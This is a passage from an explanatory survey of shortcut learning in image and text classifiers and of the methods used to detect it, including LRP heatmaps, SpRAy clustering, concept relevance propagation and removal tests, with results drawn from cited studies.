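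Ordinary deep networks behaved somewhat like BagNets. VGG-16, a 16-layer network, correctly classified 90.1% of normal pictures and 79.4% of versions with the same local patterns in a scrambled arrangement. Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 small squares most relevant to the 33-pixel BagNet, about an eighth of the picture. This reduced VGG-16's average confidence in its leading category to 0.19. When they instead chose the squares by applying integrated gradients to VGG-16 itself, its average confidence was 0.25. The 152-layer ResNet was less sensitive, with average confidences of 0.39 and 0.58 in the same two tests. This suggests that deeper networks make more use of larger arrangements.

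Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on the older patch-based models mostly through better-tuned features, without adopting a very different strategy. The results on scrambled pictures support this for VGG-16. The masking test is weaker evidence because covering the most informative parts of an object would hurt almost any classifier, whatever its strategy.

### Texture and shape

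The sheep heatmaps suggested that the shallow model used texture and the deep one used shape. But a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and other researchers suggested that deep networks rely more on texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually classified these pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture.

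Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the design of that experiment. The textures also contained colours and parts of outlines, and they filled the background as well as the object, so the networks had more texture than shape to use. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

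Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 pictures from 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

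| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

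The two ResNet-50 rows are the most useful for judging depth because both networks have 50 layers. Longer training on more heavily altered pictures raised the accuracy that remained after the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%. Some of this gain may have come from alterations in modern training that can resemble the test. EfficientNet also had modern training but kept only 24%, so training isn't the only factor.

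The poor results on the finer shuffle are consistent with BagNets' success with small patches. The shuffled pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one piece. The rest cross a cut, so even a BagNet would find few of its usual patterns.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. The networks depended most on local shape in everyday photographs, more on colour in medical images, and more on texture in satellite images. All the networks had the same depth, so the differences came from the data and partly from ImageNet pretraining. In the main comparison, only the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet.

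A classifier that relies on texture may be using relevant content. Wool is part of a sheep, and the texture of a ploughed field may be what a satellite classifier should recognise. A network that recognises shapes perfectly could still rely on irrelevant content, such as the shape of a hurdle when detecting a horse.

### Words and names in text

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar comparison for text, between two kinds of model that were almost equally accurate at sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The posts came from the collection in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found the header problem, but with the headers removed. A support vector machine using word counts, weighted by how rare each word is, labelled 80.10% of 7,532 test posts correctly. The best of three convolutional networks labelled 80.19% correctly.

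LRP showed that the shallow model relied on some words unrelated to the topic. Its 30 most relevant words for medicine included "she", and those for space included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training posts, 79% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group. Because the shallow model is linear, there is little doubt that it used the names. The network's top words for space were "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA".

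It is much less clear that depth kept the network from using irrelevant words. The network had only one convolutional layer before its output layer, with 800 filters, each covering two consecutive words. Its main advantage was word2vec, a set of 300 numbers for each word that other researchers had computed from a large amount of unlabelled text. Words with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the network could treat "weightlessness" as evidence for space although the word never appeared in the training posts. Words missing from word2vec were all represented by the same list of zeros, so the network could not distinguish one unlisted name from another.

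The lists of top words are not entirely comparable either. The shallow model's relevance for a word combines all its occurrences in a post, while the network's relevance is for a single occurrence. "She" ranked so high for the shallow model because one medical post used it 18 times.

Arras and colleagues also tried to measure the difference. They summarised each post using its relevance values and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the topic from the summaries. It was right for 80.8% of the network's summaries and 79.8% of the shallow model's. The difference is small, and a model would not score lower for relying on names, because "henry" does help to identify posts about space within this collection.

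In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) compared newer models on 50,000 film reviews, using half of them for testing. A support vector machine with word counts reached 89.6%, and RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a lot of text, reached 93.0%. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order, was trained on the reviews alone and reached only 85.2%. The deep models beat word counts only when pretrained, although the networks also differed in design.

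Shanto and colleagues used SHAP to explain both kinds of model. It highlighted sensible words such as "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" for the transformers, and the shallow model's most important words were similar. Since the reviews contained no known artefact, the comparison can't show whether either kind of model would have ignored one.

### Shallow and deep anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal examples look like and scores new inputs by how unusual they are. Factories use them to find faulty products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compares three types on MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 products and materials in which every defect is marked. The shallow detector, kernel density estimation, measures how far a picture is from the normal pictures, pixel by pixel. An autoencoder, a network trained to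 compress and rebuild normal pictures, measures how badly it rebuilds a new one. The deep detector measures distances between features from a version of VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet.

Over the 15 categories, the AUC averages 0.64 for the shallow detector, 0.63 for the autoencoder and 0.88 for the deep detector. To measure whether a detector was right for the wrong reasons, Kauffmann and colleagues compared its heatmap with the marked defect:

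Clever Hans score = AUC − match between heatmap and defect

with both quantities multiplied by 100. The match is a cosine similarity, which is 100 when the heatmap and the marked defect have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap. By this measure, the deep detector had the strongest Clever Hans effects as well as the best AUC. Its heatmaps for faulty zippers, for instance, highlighted the edge of the fabric more than the gap in the teeth.

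However, a detector can get a high Clever Hans score just by being accurate, because the score is its AUC minus how well its heatmaps match the defects. For zippers, the deep detector had an AUC of 92.4 and a match of 17.5, which gave a score of 74.9. The shallow detector had an AUC of 61.4 and a match of 7.7, which gave a score of 53.7. The deep detector's heatmaps were closer to the defects, but it got the worse score. The results show that all three detectors often had heatmaps far from the defect, but the scores are poor evidence that the deep one relied more on irrelevant content.

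The shallow detector failed most strikingly on wood, where it had an AUC of 94.7 but its heatmaps mainly showed the grain. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows the same problem with a liquid stain. Kauffmann and colleagues trace it to the structure of the model. When pictures have many pixels, the distances to all the normal pictures become similar, so the score is roughly the squared difference from the average normal picture. If the grain differs from this average by 0.1 at each of 50,000 pixels, and a hole differs by 1.0 at each of 200 pixels, the grain contributes 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 to the score and the hole contributes 200.

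In this example the grain gets most of the relevance, but it would also add about 500 to the score of undamaged wood. The extra 200 from the hole separates the damaged piece from the others. A heatmap dominated by grain therefore doesn't prove that the detector used the grain to identify the damage, although it suggests that a change in the grain could cause errors.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that a shallow defect detector based on pixel distances was using fine-grained noise across the picture. They then switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that smooths away this noise. Although picture quality improved, the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

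The score of PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained deep network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Deep features therefore helped, but so did a small change to the shallow detector. The change was to raise pixel differences to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which gives large local differences more weight than faint, widespread noise. With this change, the shallow detector's score fell from 0.91 to 0.83, nearly as small a drop as PatchCore's. These figures cover only the five product categories in which the shallow detector had worked well.

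Pretrained features can also miss differences that pixel distances catch. One test in the 2020 study used brightened handwritten digits. The shallow detector and the autoencoder both had a perfect AUC of 100, but the deep detector had 13.7, far worse than guessing. The deep detector's features came from a network trained to recognise letters, a task in which brightness hardly matters.

### Simplicity bias

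Neural networks tend to learn simple cues before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Their training helps explain this. In the usual training method for classifiers, each example pushes up the score of its correct category with a strength of one minus the network's current confidence in that category. If an untrained network is 50% confident that a picture shows a horse, the push is 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the tag and is 99% confident, the push from the same picture is only 0.01, so the network learns little more about horses from it.

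*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this with data in which a simple cue and several complicated ones each predict the label perfectly. Randomising the simple cue reduced the trained networks' AUC to about 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising the complicated cues left it at 1.00. The networks were therefore using only the simple cue. This happened in networks with one or two layers and in advanced convolutional networks, which were tested on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph.

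Simplicity bias therefore persists in deep networks and also occurs in shallow ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias can still do harm after obvious shortcuts are removed. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when the data are balanced, because some groups are simpler for networks to learn than others.

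Real artefacts are usually less reliable predictors than the simple cue in these experiments. The horse tag appears in only a fifth of the horse pictures, so a network has to learn something else to recognise the rest. How simple a cue is also depends on what the network can already do. A network trained from scratch may learn a line of text in a corner much more easily than the shape of a horse, but one that can already recognise zebras and sorrels only needs to combine features it has to recognise a horse.

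### What pretraining makes easy

If pretraining can make the right content easy for a classifier to use, it can also make the wrong content easy to use. This matters because developers now often train small classifiers on features from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) compared four ResNet-50 networks pretrained in different ways. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned without labels or captions, by giving similar features to different crops of the same picture. The fourth network learned from ordinary labels. The researchers used each network's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They tested the truck classifiers on pictures that all had a logo added, and the fish classifiers on a balanced set of pictures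 that all contained a person. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

All four networks have the same design, so depth can't explain these differences. The logo mainly affected CLIP, probably because text in a picture helps match the picture with its caption. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. People in the picture caused the largest drop for Barlow Twins, whose training on crops favours whatever is often near the centre. The network trained on labels also lost two points on the fish, so some of the drop may be because these pictures are harder.

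A CLIP network also came closest to human performance in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test. That network was a vision transformer and this one is a ResNet-50, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a classifier can use shape much as people do and still rely on a logo.

Kauffmann and colleagues found these cues with BiLRP, a form of LRP that explains why a network treats two pictures as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products of their matching features. If one picture has the features (3, 1) and another has (2, 1), their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. BiLRP traces each feature back to both pictures and divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture. If the first feature comes entirely from lettering in both pictures, the pair of lettered regions gets 6 of the 7. The method needs no labels, so developers can use it before they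 know what the features will be used for.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, treated pairs of COVID-19 chest X-rays as similar because of text printed on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on its features had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes, but all its false positives came from an online collection. It misclassified 10 of the 25 negative test X-rays from that collection and none of the 45 from the NIH.

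Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that classifiers can inherit such problems from a foundation model, and that the problems come less from the data than from how the model learns. The comparison of the four ResNets is good evidence for this. The X-ray case is less clear because nearly all the negative training pictures came from the NIH and all the positive ones from the online collection. DeGrave and colleagues had shown that a network can learn to tell such sources apart without inheriting this behavior from a foundation model.

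### What explains the 2016 result

These comparisons show that depth itself doesn't make a classifier rely on the object. Networks of equal depth used different cues after different training, and some deep networks used the horse tag. A better explanation for the difference between the two models is that different cues were easy for each to learn. The shallow model had a small training set, separate features for each corner, and no earlier training on boats or horses. The deep network already had features for many of the objects it had to detect.

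Depth may still have helped indirectly. A network with many layers can learn features from one collection of images and reuse them on another, whereas SIFT computes its descriptors the same way whatever images it processes. No one has measured how much of the difference came from pretraining and how much from the separate areas or the training pictures.

This explanation also fits the cases where the deep model did use context. Chairs, tables and sofas often appear in the same picture, so pretrained features for one are useful evidence for the others. The model learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes during fine-tuning, when padding became available as an easy new cue and nothing in its earlier training had taught it to ignore padding.

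## How can thousands of explanations be searched for shared strategies?

Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL categories but missed the padding that the deep network used to recognise aeroplanes, even though it is visible in the heatmaps. People overlook such cues partly by chance. If a classifier uses a cue in 2% of a category's pictures, ten randomly chosen heatmaps have an 18% chance of including one of them, and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. A single odd heatmap is also easy to dismiss. A band of relevance along one edge could be noise, and only its recurrence in other pictures suggests that the classifier has a rule. Looking at every heatmap is rarely practical. At five seconds each, the heatmaps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take nearly 1,800 hours.

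### Picking a few explanations to read

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they also proposed SP-LIME (submodular pick), a rule for choosing which explanations a person should read. It arranges the explanations in a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. Each cell contains the size of the word's coefficient, ignoring its sign. The importance of word j is the square root of its column's total:

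Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)

SP-LIME first picks the explanation whose words have the greatest total importance. It then picks the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered, and repeats this step until it has as many explanations as the reader has time to read.

Suppose that, out of 100 explanations, "God" has a coefficient of 0.2 in 80, "Posting" has 0.4 in 10, and one person's name has 0.36 in a single explanation. Their importances are 4, 2 and 0.6. Once the reader has an explanation containing "God", that word adds no value to further explanations, so the method soon selects one containing "Posting". It may never select the one containing the name. The reader also doesn't learn how many texts share each cue.

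SP-LIME needs columns that mean the same thing in every row. Words meet this requirement, but LIME's superpixels don't, because the fifth superpixel may cover a hoof in one picture and a cloud in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by properties such as colour, but left this for later work.

### Grouping heatmaps by position

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares pictures by position instead. It groups heatmaps that have their relevance in similar places, so a person can inspect a few groups rather than every heatmap. The steps are:

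1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Lay a 20-by-20 grid over each heatmap and add up the relevance in each cell, which turns the heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph by linking each heatmap to the few whose lists are most like its own. The number of these neighbours is the logarithm of the number of pictures, or about five for 150 pictures.
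4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for the first big jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of groups.
6. Assign each heatmap to a group with a standard clustering algorithm, and inspect the groups.

The Laplacian is L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L gives every heatmap i a number vᵢ. If the squares of these numbers add up to one, the eigenvalue is

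λ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. One eigenvalue is always zero, because giving every heatmap the same number makes every difference zero. A second eigenvalue near zero means that the heatmaps can have clearly different numbers while linked ones have nearly the same. This is possible only if the graph consists of groups with few links between them.

For example, six heatmaps, A to F, might have 90%, 85%, 80%, 20%, 15% and 10% of their relevance in the bottom left corner. Linking each heatmap to its two nearest neighbours joins A, B and C in one triangle and D, E and F in another. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second shows that there are two groups.

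Real groups are seldom so separate. If C has 60% and D has 40%, they become each other's nearest neighbour, and a link connects the triangles. The Laplacian is then:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

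Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so the signs alone separate A, B and C from D, E and F. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of the Laplacian that adjusts for the number of links, which lets them compare categories of different sizes.)

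### Four strategies for "horse"

Among the 20 categories, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue for the shallow model, followed by "boat". SpRAy divided the horse heatmaps into four groups. In one group, the relevance was on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two on the copyright tag. One of the tag groups contained upright pictures and the other wide pictures, probably because shrinking every heatmap to the same square changes the tag's shape and position.

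The same analysis of the deep network's heatmaps found only one group, and so did an analysis of the photographs themselves. The four groups therefore reflect how the shallow model used the photographs, not just differences between them. Comparing the two models' average precision would instead have singled out categories such as "bird", "dog" and "sheep".

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag when they ran this analysis, so the analysis shows that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The "aeroplane" result is better evidence that SpRAy can reveal an unknown cue.

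### The padding around the aeroplanes

The network needed square pictures, so the researchers scaled each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the remaining space by repeating the edge pixels. They then kept only the central 227 by 227 pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels ends up with about 17 rows of padding at the top and 17 at the bottom, together 15% of the picture. When the edge is clear sky, the padding is smooth and blue.

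The deep network's eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had several unusually large gaps. The photographs also fell into groups, one of aeroplanes in clear sky and another of aeroplanes on the ground. But the heatmaps for some of the sky pictures formed a small, separate group in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders.

The outside-inside relevance ratio had not indicated a problem. The deep network's average ratio for "aeroplane" was 0.09, its lowest for any category. But an average can easily hide a small group of pictures with high ratios. For example, if the ratio were 0.5 in a tenth of the pictures and 0.04 in the rest, the average would be only about 0.09.

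Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the network used the padding by making the pictures square in other ways. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it, or filled the added space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours. With noise, the relevance on the border disappeared while the centre of the heatmap stayed almost the same.

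Noise is unusual in photographs and might lower any score, so the tests on pictures without aeroplanes are more convincing. In those tests, sky-blue padding raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was also stronger for about 3,800 wide pictures, which have padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which have it at the sides. A network that associates aeroplanes with plain sky above and below would produce this pattern, but general damage to the pictures would not.

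The researchers warn that such a network could often report aeroplanes in an empty sky. That is plausible, but an average rise in score does not show how many pictures would cross the threshold.

### Searching ImageNet

Comparing eigenvalues by hand is manageable for 20 categories but not for ImageNet's thousand. Anders, Weber and colleagues automated this step in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). They grouped each category's heatmaps in several ways, measured the distance between groups relative to the spread within them, and averaged the results into a separability score, τ.

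If one group of heatmaps lies at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and another at 7, 8 and 9, the group means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5. The squared distances from the group means to the overall mean add up to 18, and the squared distances from the heatmaps to their own group's mean add up to 4, which gives a ratio of 4.5. If the groups were closer together, at 3, 4, 5 and 5, 6, 7, the ratio would fall to 0.5. The study's score applies a normalised version of this comparison to the eigenvectors.

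Anders and colleagues first tested the score τ with planted cues, artefacts that experimenters add so that they know what a model could rely on. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the training pictures of one digit. When they coloured every test picture, the accuracy of five networks fell from at least 98% on clean digits to below 30%, and τ was high for all five. τ was near zero for the network trained with coloured eights, although it often mistook other coloured digits for eights. For the digit one, τ was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

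They then ranked the ImageNet categories for VGG-16 and checked by eye for artefacts in the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, categories with artefacts usually ranked above those without. Among the random 63 and the bottom 20, the ranking was close to chance, and some of the lowest-scoring categories also had artefacts. The score therefore seems useful only at its upper end, where the evidence is limited to 20 categories that the researchers judged themselves.

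The search turned up many kinds of non-target content:

| Category | What the group of heatmaps highlighted |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark at the bottom left |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, and a watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | The lid of one computer, rendered from the same angle with different designs |
| Stole (a shawl) | Mannequin heads, and in another group rounded picture corners |
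| Jigsaw puzzle | One repeated pattern of cut lines |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

To measure how much an artefact mattered, Anders and colleagues added it to every test picture from 100 categories and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy on the originals. The jigsaw pattern reduced accuracy drastically, and the characters from the carton pictures also clearly reduced it. The watermark on the garbage trucks, the rounded corners and the watermark at the bottom right of the cartons had little effect. The carton watermark also occurs in many other categories.

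The results for the jigsaw pattern and the garbage truck watermark are both harder to interpret than they seem. Interlocking pieces are arguably what makes something a jigsaw puzzle, so a network that responds to them may be using relevant content. Adding the watermark to an image of a dog doesn't make the network classify it as a garbage truck, but the watermark may still help the network distinguish garbage trucks from other lorries.

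A mannequin head is harder to paste into arbitrary pictures than a watermark. For such cues, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for pictures with and without the cue. The classifier's weights define a direction, and adding this direction to another picture's activations simulates the cue. Doing this for the mannequin head at one intermediate layer lowered the average score of the correct category from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a picture's largest score, and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. But heatmaps for this direction highlighted the stole as well as the head, so part of the rise may have come from simulating a stole. At a later layer, the direction corresponded almost entirely to the head.

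Simpler searches can miss this kind of cue. Anders and colleagues also tried a method that looks for backdoors by finding outliers among a network's activations. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger to training pictures from other categories and relabelling them as the target category. The method found every picture that had been given a small grey patch and relabelled "airplane", but it did no better than chance when the patch was on a quarter of the real aeroplanes. An aeroplane with a patch is not an outlier among aeroplanes, as a frog labelled "airplane" would be. The method would also fail if the network ignored the patch.

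### Cues that position cannot separate

Comparing heatmaps cell by cell works best when a cue stays in one place. Suppose each heatmap has a relevance of 1 in one of its 400 cells and 0 elsewhere. The heatmaps of two pictures with the same watermark in different corners are then √2 apart, the same distance as if the pictures had different cues in those corners. If a watermark in one picture and a hurdle in another fall in the same cell, the distance is zero. SpRAy can therefore split one cue into several groups or put different cues in the same group.

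A cue that covers the whole picture, such as a sepia tone or sharpness, has no position to compare. The coloured digits were an exception because Anders and colleagues kept separate relevance values for red, green and blue. If they had added these together, as people often do when drawing a heatmap, the colour would have been much harder to find.

A cue that the classifier uses in every picture is a different problem, because it produces one large group and no eigengap. The shallow model's use of plain sky to recognize "aeroplane" was not obvious from the eigenvalues, but the researchers could see it in a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. Delzer and Bender's trouble with complex cues and unbalanced data is another reason not to assume that a classifier ignores irrelevant content just because no groups appear.

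SpRAy can also group explanations by the relevance of a network's internal features, which respond to the same thing wherever it appears in an image. The groups for "swimming trunks" were most clearly separated at an intermediate layer, while the laptop lid and the mountain bike border stood out most in the original pixels. The two most distinct groups of swimming trunks showed nothing wrong. The bare upper bodies were in the third most distinct of the 32 groups, so checking only the most distinct one would have missed them.

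### Grouping by concept

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses internal features to show what a classifier recognised as well as where. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP back to a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one chosen feature, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels, producing a separate heatmap for that feature.

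In the two-layer network used earlier to compare LRP's rules, keeping only hidden neuron A gives the grass a relevance of −1.0, and keeping only B gives it 0.2. Ordinary LRP gives only their sum, −0.8, which does not show that grass counts in favour of a horse through B.

To find out what a feature represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it was most relevant to the prediction and crop them to the relevant part. They use relevance rather than activation because a feature can activate strongly without affecting the prediction. In one network, several features responded to the buttons in the same pictures, but those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop".

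In a photograph of a safe, VGG-16's heatmap highlighted a band across the middle that contained a faint watermark. The most relevant features in that band responded to white strokes in writing. Switching off 20 of them in turn changed the network's confidence, but the watermark was not decisive for recognising the safe. The researchers then looked for other categories that relied on one of these features, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. SpRAy would have had trouble connecting these pictures, because it examines one category at a time and compares heatmaps by position.

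The same feature also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, which are legitimate evidence for those categories. Because one feature can respond to different cues, someone still has to check what it responds to in each category.

People can inspect a few features this way, but a large network has thousands. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe neurons automatically. SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, usually about 30, and crops them to the relevant part. A version of CLIP, which represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers, converts each crop into a list, and the average of these lists describes the neuron. A user can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages are closest to the list for that word.

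A typed search finds only concepts that someone thinks to look for, so SemanticLens also compares every neuron with a list of expected concepts and picks out those that match none. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the unmatched neurons relevant to "ox" included ones for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues tested some of these cues with generated pictures that contained no ox. When the pictures showed only a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart, the network's "ox" scores separated them from real ox pictures with an AUC above 0.98. With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half the pictures. Testing cues one at a time can evidently underestimate their combined effect.

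Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 more categories and found relevant neurons for background or spurious content in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This suggests the problem is common in such networks, but relevance alone does not show how often these neurons change a prediction. The descriptions also depend on CLIP. If a neuron responds to both watermarks and whiskers, its average may resemble neither.

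### Features in text classifiers

Word position helps little in comparing texts, because the sixth word of one post is unrelated to the sixth word of another. Comparing individual words, as SP-LIME does, misses cues that many different words express. Comparing single neurons is unreliable because they often respond to several unrelated things (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

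A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these mixtures. It converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |hᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives a shorter explanation but a less accurate reconstruction, so some of what the classifier uses may be missing from the features.

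Gradient times input works the same way on these features as on pixels. If a feature for email headers has a value of 3, and raising it by 1 would raise the "atheism" score by 0.4, its attribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Averaging these attributions over thousands of posts would show how much the classifier relies on headers, regardless of which header words appear or where.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining these features. For each feature, SAEfarer shows the passages that activate it, the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on those texts, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's value. One feature in a classifier of news topics responds to sports statistics. If the classifier often labelled business articles "sport" when this feature was active, a user could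 see the pattern without reading every article. But this correlation wouldn't establish that the feature caused the errors, because other words about sport in those articles might have caused them.

*UNMASK* (2026) therefore separates finding suspicious patterns in the training data from testing whether a text classifier relies on them. It counts an attribute a as a candidate if it changes the probability of a label y:

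P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

The header word "Posting" in the newsgroup data easily meets the definition, but so would "spacecraft" in posts about space. The definition therefore covers both artefacts and words about the text's subject. A classifier may also use only some of the candidates, so the second stage tests their causal effect on the model.

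## When does an explanation misreport what the classifier uses?

Searching thousands of heatmaps for shared strategies only works if the heatmaps match what the classifier computes. Researchers call the degree of this match faithfulness. It is hard to measure because nobody has a correct heatmap for a large network to compare against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests and examples small enough to solve by hand, and both have exposed ways that explanations mislead.

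### Removing the most relevant parts first

The most common measure of faithfulness is the removal test, also called pixel flipping. A researcher removes the part of the input that the explanation ranks as most relevant, runs the classifier again, removes the next part, and so on. If the ranking is right, the classifier's score should fall quickly.

For the tagged photograph and the toy horse classifier, removing the tag, then the shape, then the grass lowers the score from 1.7 to −0.3, then −0.7, then −1.0. These three scores are on average 2.37 below the original. Removing the parts in the opposite order gives scores of 1.4, 1.0 and −1.0, which are on average only 1.23 below it. When two methods are compared over many inputs, the one with the larger average fall ranks the parts better.

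Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, applied the test to words. They masked a tenth of each text at a time, starting with the words scored most relevant, and recorded how far the classifier's performance dropped. They also ran the test with random relevance scores, since masking words in any order lowers performance. The methods sometimes gave contradictory explanations of the same text. Gradient-based methods did best overall across this and several other measures.

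Bach and colleagues supported their Fisher vector heatmaps with a removal test, in which replacing the most relevant patches first lowered the score faster than replacing patches at random. The replacements came from the model's description of typical patches, so each new patch was ordinary by itself but inconsistent with the patches that overlapped it.

Most removal tests produce inputs that look less like the training data. No training photograph has a grey square in the middle, so part of the fall in score may come from the covering itself, as with occlusion. Sarpong and Commey also list such implausible inputs as a hidden choice in occlusion, LIME and SHAP. A removal test can therefore share a fault with the explanation it evaluates. If grey patches themselves lower the horse score, LIME will assign importance to whatever they cover, and a removal test that uses grey patches will appear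 to confirm that result.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduced the problem by replacing regions with patches from a blurred copy of the picture, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. They concede that the results are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different scores. Another variant, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new classifier on the altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But the new classifier can switch to other cues, as the speech classifiers may have done once their recordings were equally loud, so the test no longer describes the original classifier. When only one cue is suspected, exchanging real content between two inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays, avoids much of the difficulty.

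### Randomising the network's weights

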